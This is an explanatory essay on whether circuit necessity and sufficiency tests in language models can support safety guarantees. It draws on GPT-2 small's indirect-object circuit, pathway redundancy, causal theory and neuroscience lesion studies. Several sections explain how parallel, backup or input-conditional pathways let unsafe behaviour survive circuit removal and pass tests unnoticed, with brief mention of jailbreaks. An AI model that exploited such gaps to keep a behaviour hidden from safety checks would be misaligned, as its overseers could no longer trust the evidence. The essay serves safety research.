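# Can necessity and sufficiency tests on neural network circuits support safety guarantees?

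## What do necessity and sufficiency tests on a circuit measure?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Engineers design how a network learns but don't specify what it learns, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. They often choose one behaviour and look for a small part of the network that produces it, called a circuit. In the necessity test, they switch off only the circuit and check whether the behaviour disappears. In the sufficiency test, they keep the circuit, switch off the rest of the network, and check whether the behaviour remains.

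Much of the interest in circuits comes from safety. A circuit that passes both tests for a harmful behaviour looks like the whole cause of the harm, and removing it looks like a way to rule the harm out. But in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) see a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and guaranteeing safety. The size of that gap depends first on what the two tests measure.

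### A transformer as a graph

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts out a score for every token that could come next. Almost all current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token itself. Attention heads and MLP layers read from this list and add their results to it. A head moves information from one position in the text to another, while an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at a single position. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the state after layer L as a sum:

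h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

Here h_0 is the encoding of the input, and Attn_k is the combined output of the heads in layer k. The scores for the next token come from the last of these states. Because every part adds to the same sum, a researcher can remove one part's contribution and still run the rest of the model.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) treats the transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. An edge joins two nodes when the output of the earlier one feeds the later one. A component is any part of this graph that a researcher can remove or overwrite on its own, such as a head, a neuron inside an MLP layer, or an edge. A circuit is a set of components proposed to produce a given behaviour. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse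 in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) used single neurons, and about 200 of them accounted almost fully for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The most familiar example of a circuit comes from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it handles unfinished prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small completes this with "Mary", the indirect object. A simple procedure gives the right answer: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

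Wang and colleagues reported a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups that carries out roughly this procedure:

- Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before and record where.
- Previous token heads and induction heads work together and supply the same information by another route.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass that information on, which steers later heads away from "John".
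- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Negative name mover heads do the opposite and lower the score of the name they attend to.
- Backup name mover heads take over the copying if a researcher removes the name movers.

This result is old, and GPT-2 small is much smaller than current systems, a limitation Wang and colleagues already noted in 2022. But *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used the task as a test bed, because success is easy to score and there is an existing circuit to compare with.

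### The two tests as formulas

A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. For a prompt x, let the logit difference d(x) be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". When d(x) is zero, the two names are equally likely, and each additional unit multiplies the odds in favour of "Mary" by about 2.7. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this measure more than the alternatives. It isolates the choice between the two names, because a component that raises both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged.

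Ablating a component means replacing its activation (the numbers it passes on) with zero, an average, or a value from another input. The choice of replacement can change the result. Wang and colleagues used averages over prompts with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so an ablated head still supplied general information, such as that a name belongs at this point, and lost only the information about which name.

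Write F(M) for the average of d over the test prompts when the whole model M runs. Write F(M∖C) for the same average after ablating the circuit C, and F(C) for the average after ablating everything outside it. The tests then give two scores, which Barez and colleagues define for any numerical measure of a behaviour:

necessity = 1 − F(M∖C) / F(M)

sufficiency = F(C) / F(M)

Suppose that a model has an average logit difference of 4.0, and that ablating a circuit reduces it to 0.2. The necessity score is then 1 − 0.2/4.0 = 0.95. If the circuit alone, with everything else ablated, reaches 3.6, the sufficiency score is 3.6/4.0 = 0.90. Most researchers would be pleased with these scores because, according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour, and few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient at once. For an unsafe behaviour,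 the arithmetic would be the same, but the logit difference d would be defined differently, perhaps as the logit of a compliant first word minus the logit of a refusing one.

The two tests measure different properties, and a circuit can pass one and fail the other. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) gives an example of each. A circuit that performs one indispensable step of a task passes only the necessity test, while one that duplicates work done elsewhere in the network passes only the sufficiency test.

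Neither test has an agreed pass mark, and the usual standard for necessity is low. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024), a study of how language models complete syllogisms, calls a circuit necessary if ablating it decreases performance. That standard is reasonable for identifying which components take part in a task, but it is far too weak for safety, because a circuit would pass even if a harmful behaviour only fell from 90 per cent of prompts to 20 per cent when it was ablated. Shi and colleagues proposed a stricter test, in which the model's performance without the circuit must be statistically independent of the original model's performance. The indirect object circuit failed this test, so some information relevant to the task remained after the circuit was removed. It passed their more lenient test, which requires only that removing the circuit does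 more damage than removing a random one of the same size.

A sufficiency score also depends on what "everything outside the circuit" covers. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left every MLP layer running. When they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first, GPT-2 small could no longer do the task. Their result shows that 26 of the 144 heads can supply most of what the heads contribute to the task, provided that the MLP layers stay in place. Every sufficiency score has a condition like this, which readers can't see from the score alone.

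### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria, and later work has mostly kept the names. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the output of the full model on the task. They measured it as the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, which came to 0.46, or 13 per cent of 3.56, and so credited the circuit with 87 per cent of the model's performance. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) measures faithfulness from a different zero point, the score of the model with everything ablated, F(∅):

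faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

With an F(∅) of 0.1 in the invented example, this gives 3.5/3.9, again about 0.90.

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit's behaviour matches the model's, not how well the circuit performs the task. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers, for example, may favour "Mary" more strongly than GPT-2 small does. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, therefore scores the two separately. One metric rewards finding the components that help with the task, and the other penalises any difference between circuit and model, in either direction.

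Completeness is how far the circuit includes every component that matters to the behaviour, including components that matter only after others are gone. Wang and colleagues illustrate the need for it with a model that runs two identical circuits side by side, either of which is enough. One of them alone is perfectly faithful, and it is only half of the explanation. Their criterion is that circuit and model should stay alike under further damage. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

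|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small. If K is empty, this is the faithfulness gap. If K is the whole circuit, the formula compares the model without its circuit to a model with everything ablated, which is in effect the necessity test. The two standard tests therefore check two subsets out of a very large number: 26 heads alone have about 67 million.

There are too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small scores, and the circuit looked complete. They then searched for subsets with large scores, adding one node at a time to make the score as large as possible. The highest score they found was 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. Most of the subsets found this way mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced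 a better method of finding faithful circuits, also offers no proof that its circuits are complete, because completeness is so hard to test.

Papers use "completeness" to mean different things. Arora and colleagues use it for the score that remains after ablating the circuit once, where 0 is perfect. This is a rescaled necessity test, and a circuit can do very well on it but still fail the more demanding completeness criterion from 2022.

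A circuit is minimal if every component in it contributes something. In the indirect object circuit, removing any one component changed the result by at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference, once a suitable set of other components had been removed. Shi and colleagues, who worked with edges instead of heads, could delete about 20 per cent of the circuit's edges with little loss. Minimality matters less for safety than the other two criteria because a superfluous component only makes the explanation untidy, while a component missing from the circuit may be enough to produce the behaviour.

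### Noising and denoising

Many experiments use patching, which copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. The clean run uses a prompt that produces the behaviour, and the corrupted run uses a similar prompt that does not, such as the same sentence with different names. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to find which ones break the behaviour. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to find which ones restore it.

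Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric. If a component fires only when both A and B are intact, noising A breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does not restore it, because B is still corrupted. If the component needs only one of A and B, noising A does no visible harm, because B still carries the signal, and denoising A restores the behaviour. A researcher who only noises one component at a time will therefore miss both A and B in the second case.

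Denoising also supports a weaker kind of sufficiency than running a circuit alone. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean activation restores the answer, even though the neuron depends on the head. This works because the clean activation was computed with all the earlier steps intact, so it already reflects their results. A component can therefore be sufficient to restore an answer when it is only the last step of a circuit and couldn't produce the answer by itself.

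### What a guarantee would have to say

A safety guarantee is a claim that a model will not show a stated unsafe behaviour on any input in a stated range. If X is the range, and u(M, x) is 1 when model M shows the behaviour on input x and 0 when it does not, the claim is:

for every x in X, u(M, x) = 0

Even a narrow range includes a large number of prompts. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^94 possible 20-token prompts.

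A developer could want such a guarantee for the model as deployed, with every component in place, or for an edited model with the circuit removed. For the deployed model, the developer has to show that on every input in X the circuit stays inactive or a monitor catches it, and that nothing else in the network produces the behaviour. For the edited model, the guarantee depends only on what the remaining network does, including anything that becomes active only after the removal.

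A necessity test removes the circuit and runs the edited model, so its result is direct evidence about that model on the prompts tried, provided that the developer removes the circuit in the same way. A sufficiency test runs the circuit by itself, which nobody plans to deploy. It can show that the circuit can produce the behaviour, but not whether the rest of the network can too. Both tests give only indirect evidence about the model as deployed, because both alter the network before measuring it.

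| | Network concerned | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity test | Model without the circuit | Average over test prompts |
| Sufficiency test | Circuit alone | Average over test prompts |
| Guarantee for the deployed model | Intact model | Every input in the range |
| Guarantee for the edited model | Model without the circuit | Every input in the range |

Necessity and sufficiency tests that average scores over prompts can hide failures on individual prompts, even when the test and the guarantee concern the same network. In a necessity test on 10,000 prompts, the intact model might score 4.0 on average. If ablation lowers the score to 0 on 9,999 prompts but leaves it at 4.0 on the last one, the average falls to 0.0004 and the necessity score is 0.9999, yet a guarantee that ablation removes the behavior on every prompt would be false. In a sufficiency test, if the model scores 4 on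 each of two prompts and the circuit scores 8 on one and 0 on the other, the averages are equal, so a faithfulness gap computed from them is zero.

The average covers only the prompts in the test set. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching results don't describe behaviour outside the prompt distribution they came from. Wang and colleagues gave a small example using the intact GPT-2 small. On their standard prompts, the model scored the wrong name above the right one 0.7 per cent of the time. When they added a sentence that mentioned the indirect object again, such as "Mary had a good day", this rose to 23.4 per cent, though the average logit difference was still positive, at 1.23. The S-inhibition heads were now attending to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". This pattern could not have appeared in the prompts used to find the original circuit, because none of them mentioned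 the indirect object twice.

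## Why can a circuit pass both tests while another pathway remains?

A network can have more than one way of producing the same output. An invented example with four components shows how this affects the two tests. Suppose that an unsafe output U occurs when A and B are both active, or when C and D are both active:

U = (A and B) or (C and D)

A and B form one pathway, a set of components that can produce U on some input, and C and D form another. A researcher has found only A and B, and proposes them as the circuit for U. The necessity test ablates A and B and leaves C and D running, while the sufficiency test ablates C and D and leaves A and B running.

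### Parallel, backup and conditional pathways

The results depend on when C and D become active. C and D form a parallel pathway if they are active at the same time as A and B, a backup pathway if they become active only after the researcher removes A and B, and a conditional pathway if they work only on inputs that the test did not include. For example, C might respond only to Welsh text when every test prompt is in English.

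| Pathway formed by C and D | Necessity test on A and B | Sufficiency test on A and B | Can U occur after A and B are gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Fails: U remains | Passes | Yes |
| Backup | Fails: U remains | Passes | Yes |
| Conditional | Passes | Passes | Yes, on inputs outside the test |

The circuit passes the sufficiency test in all three cases, because that test switches off C and D before measuring. If C and D are a parallel or backup pathway, U survives the removal of A and B in the necessity test, which shows that a second pathway exists but not where it is. If they are a conditional pathway, removing A and B eliminates U on every test prompt, so both scores are 1 even though the edited model still produces U when prompted in Welsh.

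Real scores are rarely this clear-cut, and researchers can also miss a weak parallel or backup pathway. If C and D supply a tenth of the full effect on the test prompts, the necessity score is 0.9, which most researchers would accept. That pathway could be much stronger on other prompts.

### What removal has to achieve

To rule out U by removing components, a developer needs a blocking set, which shares at least one member with every pathway. With X again as the range of inputs that the guarantee covers, let 𝒫(x) be the collection of pathways that can produce U on input x. A set R blocks U throughout the range if

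R ∩ P ≠ ∅ for every x in X and every P in 𝒫(x)

The circuit {A, B} does not meet this condition because it shares no member with {C, D}. The pairs {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C} and {B, D} do meet it, but none of them can produce U by itself, so each would fail a sufficiency test. A set that explains how U arises can therefore differ from a set whose removal prevents it, and formal work on circuits includes a theorem relating the two.

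Sometimes a circuit is also a blocking set. If the second pathway were {A, D} instead of {C, D}, removing A and B would disable both pathways, even if the researcher didn't know about D. A necessity test can't distinguish this case from the one where the second pathway was inactive during the test.

Removing a component can also open a pathway. If a component suppresses U, as GPT-2 small's negative name mover heads suppress names, ablating it would remove that suppression. 𝒫(x) therefore has to include pathways that exist only after R is removed.

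### Overdetermination, preemption and INUS conditions

Philosophers of causation have worked on the same problem for decades. In David Lewis's 1973 counterfactual theory, one event causally depends on another if it would have happened with the other event and would not have happened without it. Ablation experiments apply this idea to networks. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers have inherited the theory's known weaknesses.

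A simple counterfactual test can miss causes when an effect is overdetermined. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock is enough to shatter it. If either rock were removed, the other would still break the bottle, so the test finds that neither throw caused the damage. Parallel pathways in a network have the same structure. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown. Mueller classes the backup heads in language models as preemption, and thinks preemption is easier to detect than overdetermination because researchers can remove the cause they know about and see what becomes important. With overdetermination, they have no known cause to start from.

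Later theories of causation handle preemption better. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses a definition from Joseph Halpern that holds some facts at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock missed and then remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's rock counts as a cause and Billy's does not. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) gives the same result. In the four-component example, we would similarly freeze C and D at the inactive values they had in the intact run, then ablate A and B. U disappears, which correctly identifies A and B as the cause of that output. But a safety guarantee concerns what could cause U in future, and nothing would hold C and D inactive in the edited model.

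An older account of causation, by J. L. Mackie, allows for several pathways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* explains that Mackie proposed in 1965 that a cause is at least an INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In the example, A is insufficient because it can't produce U alone, but it is a necessary part of the pathway {A, B}. That pathway is sufficient for U but unnecessary, because C and D can produce U too. Epidemiologists based a model of disease on this scheme, in which one disease can have several sufficient causes, and eliminating one component prevents only the cases that depend on it. A circuit that passes both tests supports the same kind of claim, because its components are necessary to one pathway but may not be necessary to the behaviour.

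In 2024 nobody had demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model, and Mueller expected the effects of several causes to add up in most cases, so that removing any one of them would make a visible difference. But Mueller did not think a quicker search justified missing a few causes. Networks may encode some kinds of behaviour redundantly more often than others, and a method that overlooks redundant causes would then give a distorted picture of those behaviours.

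### The cost of searching for a blocking set

The direct way to find a blocking set is to ablate components in combination. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Testing every triple on 10,000 prompts would take about 4.9 billion runs, which might be feasible for such a small model. But there are about 3 × 10^28 sets of 26 heads, the size of the indirect object circuit, which is far too many to test. A search can't safely stop at small sets, because a blocking set must include at least one component from every pathway. If ten pathways share no components, it needs at least ten.

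Published experiments have tested very few of the possible combinations of features. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) tested 8 triplets of features in a biology model, after a companion study had tested 20 pairs. One layer of that model had more than 4,500 features, which form over ten million pairs.

The search is much cheaper when researchers already know one pathway. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, start from a known set S and measure how much more each remaining component u matters once S is gone:

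growth(u) = (effect of ablating u with S removed) − (effect of ablating u with S present)

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so when S contains three of them, 141 candidates remain. Testing them all takes 284 measurements, two for each candidate and two shared reference measurements. On the indirect object task, this method ranked a known backup head above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model.

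Gong and colleagues also proved that no score based only on the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The two can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when each is ablated alone.

Their method would find C and D in the backup case, because once A and B are gone, ablating either C or D removes U. It would fail if a further pair, E and F, could also produce U at that point, because ablating any one of C, D, E or F would leave the other pair working. It would also fail in the conditional case, because if C responds only to Welsh, ablating it has no effect on English prompts, with or without A and B.

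### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), try to avoid the full search, whose cost they put at 2^N for N components. They classify the ways in which several components, the senders, can feed into another, the receiver:

- In an AND gate, the receiver affects the output only if all its senders are active.
- In an OR gate, one active sender is enough.
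- In an ADDER gate, each active sender contributes its own share.

The four-component example consists of two AND gates feeding an OR gate. Ordinary network operations can build both kinds of gate. Chen and colleagues give a toy transformer two heads that each output 1 when active, and pass their sum x through a function based on ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU(x − 1) is an AND gate because it gives 1 when both heads are active and 0 when only one is. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is an OR gate because it gives 1 when at least one head is active and 0 when both are off.

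Noising one sender at a time breaks an AND gate but not an OR gate, while denoising one at a time activates an OR gate but not an AND gate. Either method changes the output of an ADDER gate. Chen and colleagues therefore label a connection as part of an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and an ADDER gate if both do.

They checked these labels on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small by removing one or both connections to a receiver. The table gives the gate's remaining effect on the output, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

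| Connections left in place | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| One | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Removing one connection had almost no effect on the OR gates. This is very close to the overdetermination that nobody had demonstrated in 2024, but the result covers only single connections in a small model. Whole parallel circuits would need separate evidence. Most OR gates joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

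Chen and colleagues, like Arora and colleagues, measure completeness by removing the circuit once. They derive from the definitions that the smallest faithful circuit must contain every connection in the AND and ADDER gates but only one from each OR gate, while the smallest complete circuit must contain every connection in the OR and ADDER gates but only one from each AND gate. For the four components, the smallest faithful circuit is {A, B} or {C, D}, and the smallest complete one is a blocking set such as {A, C}. A researcher who looks for the smallest faithful circuit is therefore likely to discard the second pathway.

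This can happen in a greedy search, which tests components one after another and discards any that make no difference. In the parallel case, a greedy noising search first corrupts A. U doesn't change, because C and D still produce it, so the search leaves A corrupted. The same is true of B. Corrupting C now removes U, so the search keeps C, and then D for the same reason. It returns {C, D}, but it would have returned {A, B} if it had tested C and D first.

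A greedy denoising search begins with A, B, C and D all corrupted. Restoring A changes nothing, so A stays restored. Restoring B then produces U, so the search marks B as important and corrupts it again. Restoring C changes nothing, so C stays restored, but restoring D produces U, so D is also marked and corrupted again. The resulting set, {B, D}, is a blocking set for the test prompts.

Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of search and combined the results, which took at most twice the computation of one search. They compared the combined search with noising alone in three existing search methods, using circuits of 5,000 connections for the indirect object task. GPT-2 small still gave the right answer on 21 to 29 per cent of prompts after they removed the circuits found by noising alone, and on 9 to 21 per cent after they removed the combined circuits, depending on the method.

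They also ran a small experiment on harmful answers. Before any removal, the model's accuracy at giving the harmful responses in a dataset was 93 per cent. Removing circuits found by two existing methods reduced this to 29 and 31 per cent, and removing the combined circuit reduced it to 13 per cent. The combined circuit is better at identifying what to remove, but the result is still far from a guarantee, even on the prompts in the dataset. The classification also leaves out XOR gates, in which the receiver is active when exactly one of two senders is, so removing a sender can switch a behaviour on.

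### What an intervention licenses

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use Judea Pearl's causal ladder to make a more general argument about what any ablation experiment can support. The ladder sorts questions into three rungs by the evidence they need. The first rung, association, covers which things occur together. The second, intervention, covers what happens when someone changes something. The third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

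Ablation and patching are interventions. Suppose that changing the activations at one layer makes a model refuse harmful requests. Joshi and colleagues argue that this supports the claim that the change affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer contains the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). They add that finding a circuit proves that one exists, but not that it is the only one. If a set S has the effect, another set may have it too, so calling S "the mechanism" requires evidence that rules out the others.

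They also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About 54 per cent of the claims could be read as saying more than the method supported, or 47 per cent if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" aren't counted as overstatement. Language models did most of the annotation, so the figures are rough. One recurring pattern was calling a component "necessary" based on an ablation.

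Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the counterfactual rung because it concerns what would have happened on a particular input. This seems less of an obstacle for neural networks than for medicine, where nobody can treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with the circuit ablated, and if the network is deterministic, the result is what would have happened on that prompt under that edit. Extending the result to other prompts and edits is difficult, and their argument holds there.

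### What noising and denoising leave open

Joshi and colleagues accept that testing in both directions, as Heimersheim and Nanda recommend, is a practical step towards closing the gap. It helps most with parallel pathways. C and D are active on the test prompts, so a search that combines the two directions has a good chance of finding at least one of them.

Backup pathways are harder to find. Heimersheim and Nanda treat backup heads as OR gates, but denoising misses a backup that is fully dormant in the clean run. Denoising copies in activations from that run, and the dormant backup's activation restores nothing. To find the backup, researchers have to remove A and B first, as the necessity test and conditional co-ablation both do.

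Both tests can still miss conditional pathways. On English prompts, C is inactive in the clean run, in the corrupted run and after any ablation, so every noising or denoising experiment on those prompts would give the same result if C and D did not exist. Adding Welsh prompts would solve this particular problem, but only if the researcher thought to test Welsh.

Mueller suggests a stronger experiment that does not depend on finding the right prompt. Researchers would force an inactive component to a high activation and see whether the behaviour appears. Forcing C and D on together would produce U even from an English prompt. Forcing on only one of them would not, so researchers would still have to search over combinations. A positive result could also be a false alarm, because there may be no real input that activates both components at once. The experiment could give a developer a list of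 suspicious combinations to investigate, but an empty list would rule out U only if the search had covered every combination at every strength of activation that a real input could cause.

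## What did lesion studies show about inferring function from damage?

For more than a century, neuroscientists have used brain damage to work out what brain regions do. The damage, called a lesion, may come from a stroke, an operation or an experimenter's injection. Much as in a necessity test, they reason that if an animal loses a region and can no longer do something, the region probably did that job. Researchers now know this reasoning fails in several ways, most of which could arise in any network of connected parts.

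### Single and double dissociation

Suppose that people with damaged temporal lobes have trouble telling patterns apart by sight but not by touch. This is a single dissociation, because the damage impairs one task and spares another. Both tasks might still depend on the temporal lobes, and the visual task might be more sensitive to damage, so the dissociation doesn't show that the temporal lobes are specialised for vision.

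Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces this objection to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who raised it in 1955 with Karl Lashley's experiments on rats in mind. Lashley had found that destroying more than 15 per cent of a rat's cortex, in any location, seriously disturbed its ability to run a complex maze, while destroying up to 50 per cent had no effect on its ability to run a simpler one. A 30 per cent lesion anywhere in the cortex would therefore impair the first ability and spare the second, even if both depended on the same tissue.

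Teuber's remedy was the double dissociation, in which one patient fails the visual task and passes the tactile one, while another patient, with a lesion elsewhere, does the reverse. This pattern is hard to explain by saying that the visual task is more sensitive to damage, because the second patient should then have failed it too. Teuber thought conclusive proof of separate functions required a double dissociation. Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that separate functions do not follow logically from a double dissociation, and later called the inference a pragmatic argument that was no less valuable for that.

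*How much can we learn from double dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) shows that backup strategies alone can produce a double dissociation. In its thought experiment, human bodies are invisible, and a researcher tries to infer their structure from two tasks, writing on a blackboard and picking fruit. People normally do both standing up and with the right hand. Someone who injures the right hand can no longer write but can still pick fruit with the left. Someone who injures the legs can still write while sitting on a chair but can no longer pick fruit. The researcher would conclude that writing depends on the hand and fruit-picking on the legs, although each task normally uses the hand and the legs.

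Davies thinks such counterexamples attack a position few researchers hold. No scientific theory follows deductively from its evidence, and neuropsychologists, like other scientists, look for the best explanation of everything they have observed. Davies notes that critics have published papers with titles like "What do double dissociations prove?" but seemingly none called "What does data prove?" This is a good defence of dissociation as a scientific method, but it gives less help to anyone who wants a guarantee, because a rival to the best explanation may still be true.

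### Effects outside the damaged area

All these inferences depend on what Davies describes as the assumption that undamaged components go on working as before, as far as the damaged ones allow. Alfonso Caramazza called this transparency. Max Coltheart called it subtractivity, meaning that damage can remove parts of the system but can't add new ones. Subtractivity still allows a patient to find new uses for intact parts. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, called a similar assumption "locality" and criticised it.

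The clearest evidence against inferring function from damage comes from lesions that improve performance. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) uses the Sprague effect as an example. Damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain impairs vision, but a second lesion, in the superior colliculus on the other side, can partly restore it. The colliculus is a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes. The second lesion can't have rebuilt the circuitry for seeing, so some of that circuitry must have survived the first lesion without being able to work. A researcher who stopped after the first lesion would have attributed too much to the visual cortex.

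Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, used a simulation to test how far this problem extends. They modelled the network that connects the cortex with the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, then damaged parts of the model and measured how activity fell across the network. They applied to these results each type of inference that researchers had used to assign functions to structures. Every conventional type, including double dissociation, readily led to wrong assignments.

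Because this was a simulation, we can't tell from it how often the same mistakes occur with real patients, but it does show that double dissociation can't be relied on to prevent them when damage in one place changes activity in others. Young and colleagues also built a simple network that reproduced normal orienting behaviour, its loss after a lesion and its paradoxical return. With a more formal method of inference, they could recover from lesion effects detailed and reliable information about which structures contributed to which functions. Their method required knowledge of the connections, though they considered that knowledge insufficient on its own. Interpretability researchers have an advantage here because they can read every connection in an open model.

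Zavaglia and colleagues conclude from paradoxical lesions that, strictly speaking, researchers can infer the true causal contributions of brain regions only by evaluating every combination of intact and damaged regions. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* describes both the classical lesion studies and most modern ones as perturbing only one element at a time.

Zavaglia and colleagues divided each hemisphere into eight regions, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Their 148 stroke patients supplied 77 patterns of damage for the left hemisphere and 72 for the right, so they trained a machine-learning model to predict the missing scores. They then calculated each region's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much a player contributes to a team. If v(S) is performance when only the regions in S are intact, the value of region i is

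γᵢ = average of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] over all possible orderings of the regions

where S contains the regions that come before i in each ordering.

This method would have helped with the earlier example, in which U occurs when A and B are both active or when C and D are both active. Removing any single component leaves U in place, so all four score zero when tested one at a time. Their Shapley values are 1/4 each, which correctly shows that all four matter. But the values would also be 1/4 each if U required all four components, or if any one were enough. To prevent U, a developer would have to remove two components in the original example, one if U required all four, and four if any one were enough. Shapley values therefore don't contain enough information for a developer to choose a blocking set.

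### Silencing an area and destroying it

Modern experiments can silence a small brain area for minutes and then let it recover. This gives the brain less time to adapt than a lesion does, which seems to be an advantage. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) compared the two methods on learned skills in rats and songbirds, and found that temporary silencing could do more harm than permanent destruction.

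The rats had learned to press a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart, to get water. An earlier study from the same laboratory had found that rats kept this skill after large lesions of the motor cortex. Otchy and colleagues injected five trained rats with 100 nanolitres of muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons, in the part of the motor cortex that controls the more active forepaw. They estimated that the drug directly affected a far smaller volume than the lesions had, but the rats' timing and paw movements broke down. Two of the rats, when given larger doses, made only a few single presses and earned no rewards.

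One rat went through both procedures. It lost the skill under the lowest dose of muscimol, but when Otchy and colleagues later destroyed its motor cortex, its performance ten days afterwards was unaffected. They also disrupted the skill in another five rats by stimulating the motor cortex with light, at a level too weak to cause visible movement at rest.

In the songbird experiment, Otchy and colleagues studied Nif, a small cluster of neurons that sends excitatory signals to HVC, the area thought to generate the timing of a zebra finch's song. They destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. The birds started singing again two days later, and their songs were similar to their earlier ones. In five other birds, they silenced Nif with the drug muscimol. These birds were singing again within about 20 minutes, but their songs had degenerated into something like the babbling of young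 finches or of adults that have lost HVC. Injections just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

The rats and birds performed their skills in their original individual form the first time they tried them after the lesion, so relearning could not explain why they did so well. Otchy and colleagues had chosen these skills partly because they could prevent the animals from practising them, which would be hard with a basic ability like walking or seeing.

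To find out what happened in between, they recorded from HVC in freely moving birds while destroying Nif on one side with an electric current. Most lesions require surgery, which stops birds from singing for a day or two, so earlier researchers had missed the first hours. The current destroyed more than 80 per cent of Nif in 4 of 11 birds, and most of the analysis concerns those four. HVC's background activity fell sharply at once, then recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours. The birds resumed singing after 1.3 hours on average, and some of their early songs were severely degraded. Their songs were reliably back to normal by the second day, and by the third day HVC's activity during song differed from its earlier pattern by no more than normal recording drift. Across all the birds, greater damage to Nif was associated with greater disruption of HVC (absolute correlations of about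 0.9).

Nif normally seems to keep HVC neurons excitable enough to fire. Otchy and colleagues modelled HVC as a chain of neuron groups, each setting off the next. When they removed the input from Nif, many neurons no longer reached their firing threshold, so activity moved along the chain more slowly and often stopped before the end. The chain recovered when they let each neuron adjust its own threshold to restore its normal activity, a process called homeostatic regulation. The model predicted that birds would sing more slowly and break off more often just after losing Nif, and they did both. Otchy and colleagues could not rule out other mechanisms. Their explanation is also less certain for the rats, because nobody had yet identified the circuits below the cortex that produce the lever presses.

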